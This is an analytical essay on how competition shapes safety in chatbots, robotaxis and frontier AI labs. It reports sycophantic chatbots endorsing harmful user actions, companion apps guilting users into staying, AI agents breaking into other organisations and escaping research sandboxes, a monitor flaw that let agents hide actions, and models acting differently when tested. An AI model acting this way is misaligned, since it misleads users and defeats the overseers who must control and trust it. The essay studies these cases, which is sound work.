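Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or hurting someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who consulted a flattering model about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

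Users' trust in flattering chatbots makes it harder to rely on customers to correct the problem. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and tended to see them as unbiased, while they saw the disagreeable ones as biased. Buyers therefore not only fail to notice flattery but mistake it for a virtue, so a company would struggle to charge more for a franker chatbot.

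Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Models that did so moderately were the most appealing and created more attachment, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's mental or social health. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, and those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

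Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt. In experiments, these tactics increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, but they also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A manager who looked only at this week's messages would keep the tactics, even though they might reduce next year's subscriptions.

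Most of these studies lasted minutes or weeks and compared versions that the researchers had designed to differ sharply. They are good evidence that flattery helps a chatbot in the short run, but they don't show whether customers eventually tire of it. Some customers will probably tire of it sooner than others. A company that uses a model to check contracts loses money when the model approves a bad clause, whereas someone who asks whether they were right to shout at their sister may never find out that the answer was poor.

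### Three self-driving companies

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the label it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, so that it wouldn't brake hard for false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, who was alone because Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one, was looking at her phone.

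Braking less for false alarms makes the ride smoother, which Uber badly needed. The *New York Times* reported that Uber's cars struggled to average 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, while Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had reported about 5,600 in California, though the two companies may have counted interventions differently. Days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving division had warned executives that its cars crashed often. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after the crash. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh nine months later and sold the division in 2020. The NTSB blamed the crash on the driver's inattention, Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak supervision.

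On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the side of the road. Its designers had intended it to pull over after a minor collision, which is sensible in most crashes because a car stopped in its lane blocks traffic. City officials had complained for months about stranded robotaxis.

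California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding and an increasingly competitive market.

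Waymo's paid rides, meanwhile, rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026.

### How safe is Waymo?

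Waymo reports that, over about 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent. An earlier Waymo paper covering 56.7 million miles reported reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists, so the advantage has not shrunk as the fleet has grown.

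Waymo produced these comparisons itself, so they call for caution. Cruise also published a comparison, claiming 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers, a few weeks before the crash that ended its service. But Waymo's record is much longer, and outsiders can check more of it. Waymo must report crashes to federal authorities, and its research has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re (Quartz, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in its own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars.

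Waymo's injury rate also depends on whether empty miles are counted. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, so there is nobody inside the car to injure. If that share held everywhere, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would mean about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger. That is still about a third of the human rate, which is not adjusted for the empty miles that human taxi drivers cover between fares.

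The record on deaths is still short. At the average American rate, human driving would result in three or four deaths over 270 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have two or fewer about a third of the time by chance. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, so we can't learn much from it about freeways.

Waymo has had trouble on freeways. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July. On 11 November, California's DMV banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that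 were slowing traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas.

Two weeks before the ban, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That doesn't prove that it expanded too fast, but a good average record evidently didn't stop it from returning to freeways with a problem it hadn't fixed. The ban has a commercial cost, since longer routes could change the price of a ride relative to Uber or Lyft (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

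### Why did the safer company win?

Customer choice is the least convincing explanation for why Uber and Cruise left the market. Uber's car was on a test drive with no paying passenger, and the state closed Cruise's service before its riders had much chance to leave. People may well choose Waymo today because they feel safe in it, but that preference came after its main rivals had gone.

Regulators did more. The DMV took away Cruise's permits in its home city, partly because of what the company had told officials, so its candour, as well as its engineering, affected its survival. Uber's case is less clear, because the company was allowed back on the road and gave up only two years later, when it was losing a lot of money.

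This suggests that the owners mattered. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Alphabet promised it another $5 billion in 2024. A company with that backing can test for years before it sells a ride. In Blume and Easley's model, too, a patient owner can outlast a more profitable rival. But General Motors was also fairly patient, and it quit only after the crash had made the wait longer and more expensive.

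Luck also played a part, since the driver who hit the woman in San Francisco could have thrown her in front of a Waymo instead. But chance doesn't explain why the Cruise car dragged her or why the company filed a false report.

I think Alphabet's patience let Waymo be careful and regulators penalized its rivals for carelessness, but three companies are too few to establish this. They differed in technology, management and timing as well as in caution, and they get attention because their outcomes are known. A careful start-up that ran out of money in 2019 would be counterevidence, but few people would remember it. Waymo's lead also may not last. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are expanding, though the Los Angeles Times reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. We would learn more about what customers reward if a less careful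 rival offered cheaper rides and went years without a notorious crash.

### Fast and slow punishment

Cruise lost its permits 22 days after the crash, and OpenAI began withdrawing its update four days after the release started. Engagement ranking has dominated social media for more than a decade, and its critics are still arguing about how to measure the harm.

How quickly companies correct a harm seems to depend more on whether people can see the change than on whether the harm is physical. A crash has a date, a place, a victim and often a video. The chatbot's flattery injured nobody as obviously, but it arrived overnight, so users could compare the new version with last week's and post the most absurd replies. If OpenAI had spread the change over ten updates, its model might have become just as flattering without a backlash.

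Harm that builds slowly usually shows up only in averages across many people. A researcher needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on mood. Individual users can't run that comparison. Platforms can run it in an afternoon, but they tend to test for effects on time spent and return visits instead. They also don't have to publish their results, whereas self-driving companies have to report their crashes.

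The law adds to the difference. Cruise and Waymo each needed the DMV's permission to drive, so the DMV could stop Cruise and restrict Waymo, and it acted against Waymo before a construction worker was hurt. An American company needs no permit to change how it ranks a feed or how warm its chatbot sounds.

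## How AI developers have behaved under competition

American companies don't need a permit to train more powerful AI models. Since 2023 the leading developers have mostly worked under safety rules they wrote and can rewrite themselves, so the history of those rules helps test how competition affects safeguards. Company documents are good evidence of what changed and when, but weaker evidence of why, because a company that gave in to competitive pressure would publish much the same explanation as one that had sincerely changed its mind.

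### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then promises, in September 2023. For example, if a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards and stop training and releasing such models until the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, leaves out the promise to stop.

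In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its test results were ambiguous. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that they could help make a weapon, and slower laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models had come out. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements.

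Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on competition, describing a collective action problem in which one developer pauses, the others carry on, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up its one-sided commitment because it expected to lose by keeping it, so competition can evidently weaken a safeguard before any developer has lost sales because of it.

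The change was smaller than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the earlier versions already had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place but gave up promises about later models, including a promise of security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing them.

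The timing of the change still gives grounds for scepticism. One of the policy's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do this, but that the possibility was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, an AI that could compress two years of progress into one. The timing does not show whether Anthropic changed the threshold because its models were getting close to it or because the old one really was too vague to apply. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

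In place of the old promise, an appendix to the policy makes three promises that depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

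The table has no row for a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the danger that the race models describe.

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has also reversed its starting point. It used to start with strong safeguards and allow itself to relax them if others were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same. The difference is greatest when companies know little about each other, because two developers following the new rule could each wait for the other to move first, while under the old rule both would start out careful. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still lists the appendix.

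Companies have copied each other's safeguards as well as their shortcuts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and 11 other companies had done so by the time of Williams and Freund's analysis. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised its published rules for model behaviour around five values on 29 October 2026, an approach similar to the written "constitution" Anthropic uses for Claude. But publishing a document costs much less than delaying a model. Williams and Freund worry that companies which copied Anthropic's promises will now follow it in removing them, without adding the risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

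### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had published a similar condition ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework objected to this condition in particular.

The clause has four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and say publicly that it is making an adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

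Several developers could each meet the condition about overall risk and together still keep that risk high. Suppose a rival releases a model without safeguards, creating a 2% chance each year that someone will use it to cause a disaster. If OpenAI then relaxed its own safeguards, the risk might rise by only 0.1 percentage points, because anyone with bad intentions could already use the rival's model. Suppose three other developers relax theirs for the same reason, and the rival then repairs its model. The risk would have fallen almost to zero if the others had kept their safeguards, but it stays near 2% because people can now misuse the other developers' models instead.

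Participants in Ziegler and colleagues' market experiment used much the same excuse for cancelling vaccine donations, that someone else would have cancelled them anyway. OpenAI's last condition limits the damage somewhat, since a company that must stay safer than its worst rival can't remove all its safeguards. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment may help more, because staff, customers and governments could then object.

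### People who left

Some employees have said that commercial pressure outweighed safety. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested.

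People who give up money to speak are probably sincere, but they are a small and unusual group. Colleagues who stay may disagree with them or may have shares to protect. These statements also don't show that rivals were to blame, since a monopolist would want attractive products too. Leike's move to Anthropic suggests that competition can even help safety, because a developer that wants to keep its safety researchers has to worry about losing them to a company they consider more careful.

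### Pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a cybersecurity test. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Over the next two months both companies held back some of their work:

| Restraint | What set it off | How long it lasted |
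|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and the growing hacking ability of a new model, Astra | Two weeks for training aimed at new releases; until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training, announced 31 August | Probably the three break-ins | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's second training pause, from 20 September | A research model that reached the internet | 11 days |
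| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October | Tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its permitted tasks | No fixed end |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was moving resources to safety as well as pausing. It did so partly to follow its own framework, which requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Two days later, OpenAI nonetheless began offering selected customers a version of Astra that refused advanced hacking requests.

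The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems, and they found ways out that its engineers hadn't known about. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that popular web software uses, so the exercise also made other companies safer. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* relies on that announcement for the length of the pause.

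OpenAI itself decided when its defences were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

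### What the restraint cost

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing products while its training was paused. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Both companies must have begun that work long before the pause, so the launches don't show that they gained from it. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the pause. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. OpenAI may not get that valuation, but seeking it suggests that the company didn't expect a short pause to ruin it.

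The new safeguards may slow OpenAI down more than the two training pauses did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20% in computing power. If that applied to all of its work, a company with a fixed number of chips would have about 17% less computing power for everything else, equivalent to losing 61 days a year. The pauses lasted 25 days in total and didn't stop all of OpenAI's work. A rival that skipped the monitoring would avoid a substantial overhead every year.

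OpenAI also had selfish reasons to hold back. Its agents had broken into another company's computers, and victims with lawyers are much more likely to make a developer pay than scattered members of the public are. An agent that ignores the limits of its task is also a poor product, since few businesses would give it their passwords. In the inequality for dropping a safeguard, the July attack made a high liability share $s$ more likely for this kind of harm. The pauses therefore show that developers can stop for a few weeks in a competitive market after a public failure, but not that they would stop before a danger had caused them public embarrassment, or for the four extra years of development required in Gan's model.

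### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

Executives have increasingly said that they can't slow down alone. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could do so without regulation. Employees made a related case for a slower pace in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps:

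1. Developers should let independent evaluators work inside their companies.
2. The industry should coordinate the pace of progress.
3. Governments should cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed only to the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

The word "can't" is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each just paused some training on its own. Their executives must mean that a long slowdown would hurt their companies more than they are willing to accept. Altman's quick reply suggests that developers will match a rival's safeguard when it doesn't delay them much. Nobody made a similar promise about speed, the subject of the essay.

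A less favorable interpretation is that the calls serve the interests of the companies that make them. If a compulsory audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion and 20% at one with revenue of $100 million, so the rule would protect the larger company from new competitors. An agreement to slow down would also preserve the leaders' positions. Rivals who jointly decide how fast to improve their products act much like a cartel, and they could face an antitrust case unless a law permits the agreement.

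Anthropic's documents contain evidence for and against this reading. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic writes that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would have little reason to write that. However, Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only a shared rule can solve the problem, it should be lobbying harder for stronger rules. A company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the public needs it, so its motive doesn't show whether the rule is a good idea.

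Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with Amodei, suggesting on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example is a fair objection to the claim that no company can wait. But his position also suits Meta, because a general slowdown is hardest on companies trying to catch up.

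On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, so the companies that had asked for a shared limit on the speed of development did not get one. Signing helped each company look responsible but did not stop its rivals from developing AI faster.

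### Laws that apply to all competitors

State laws have more force than the accord but cover little more. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has gone further with a law on audits. If every developer has to pay for an audit, none gains an advantage by skipping it.

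None of these disclosure rules limits how fast a company may train its next model. The penalties are also small compared with the industry's revenues. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and a company with $20 billion a year in revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. The rules probably have their main effect through publicity, since outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did.

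A law that holds developers to their own published plans can give them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps two documents, a compliance framework for the law and a more ambitious voluntary policy. This lets it state high aims without legal risk, but regulators can enforce only the compliance framework. A law that set the minimum safeguards itself, as a building code does, would avoid this problem, but lawmakers would first need to know which safeguards work.

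### What experts expect

Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may act too late. They also report that testing models before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

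In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This was a moderately cautious response. The safeguards let the companies keep to their schedules, and competition discourages that kind of precaution least.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the most detailed survey of expert opinion on the subject. In this Delphi study, 272 specialists rated risks over three rounds and saw each other's anonymous reasons between rounds. They gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the 24 risks. If companies and governments add no new precautions, the experts expect a 16.6% chance that competition will lead to a catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval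 12.0 to 21.6%). A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

That confidence interval reflects disagreement within the panel, not how often such panels are right. The participants study AI risk but have no record as forecasters, and some volunteered, perhaps because they were already worried. About 79% came from Europe or North America. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. When all the experts could name their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics didn't make the top five. This may be because specialists in AI races consider them more dangerous than their colleagues do, but the two questions also differed in wording.

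The panel expected precautions to reduce the risk from competition more than the other top risks. With "pragmatic" precautions, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition fell from 16.6% to 7%, a drop of 58%. For dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, it fell by a little over 40%, to 12% each. The experts seem to think governments and companies could change the race with reasonable effort. But the survey didn't specify the precautions, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary accord and another an enforceable limit on training.
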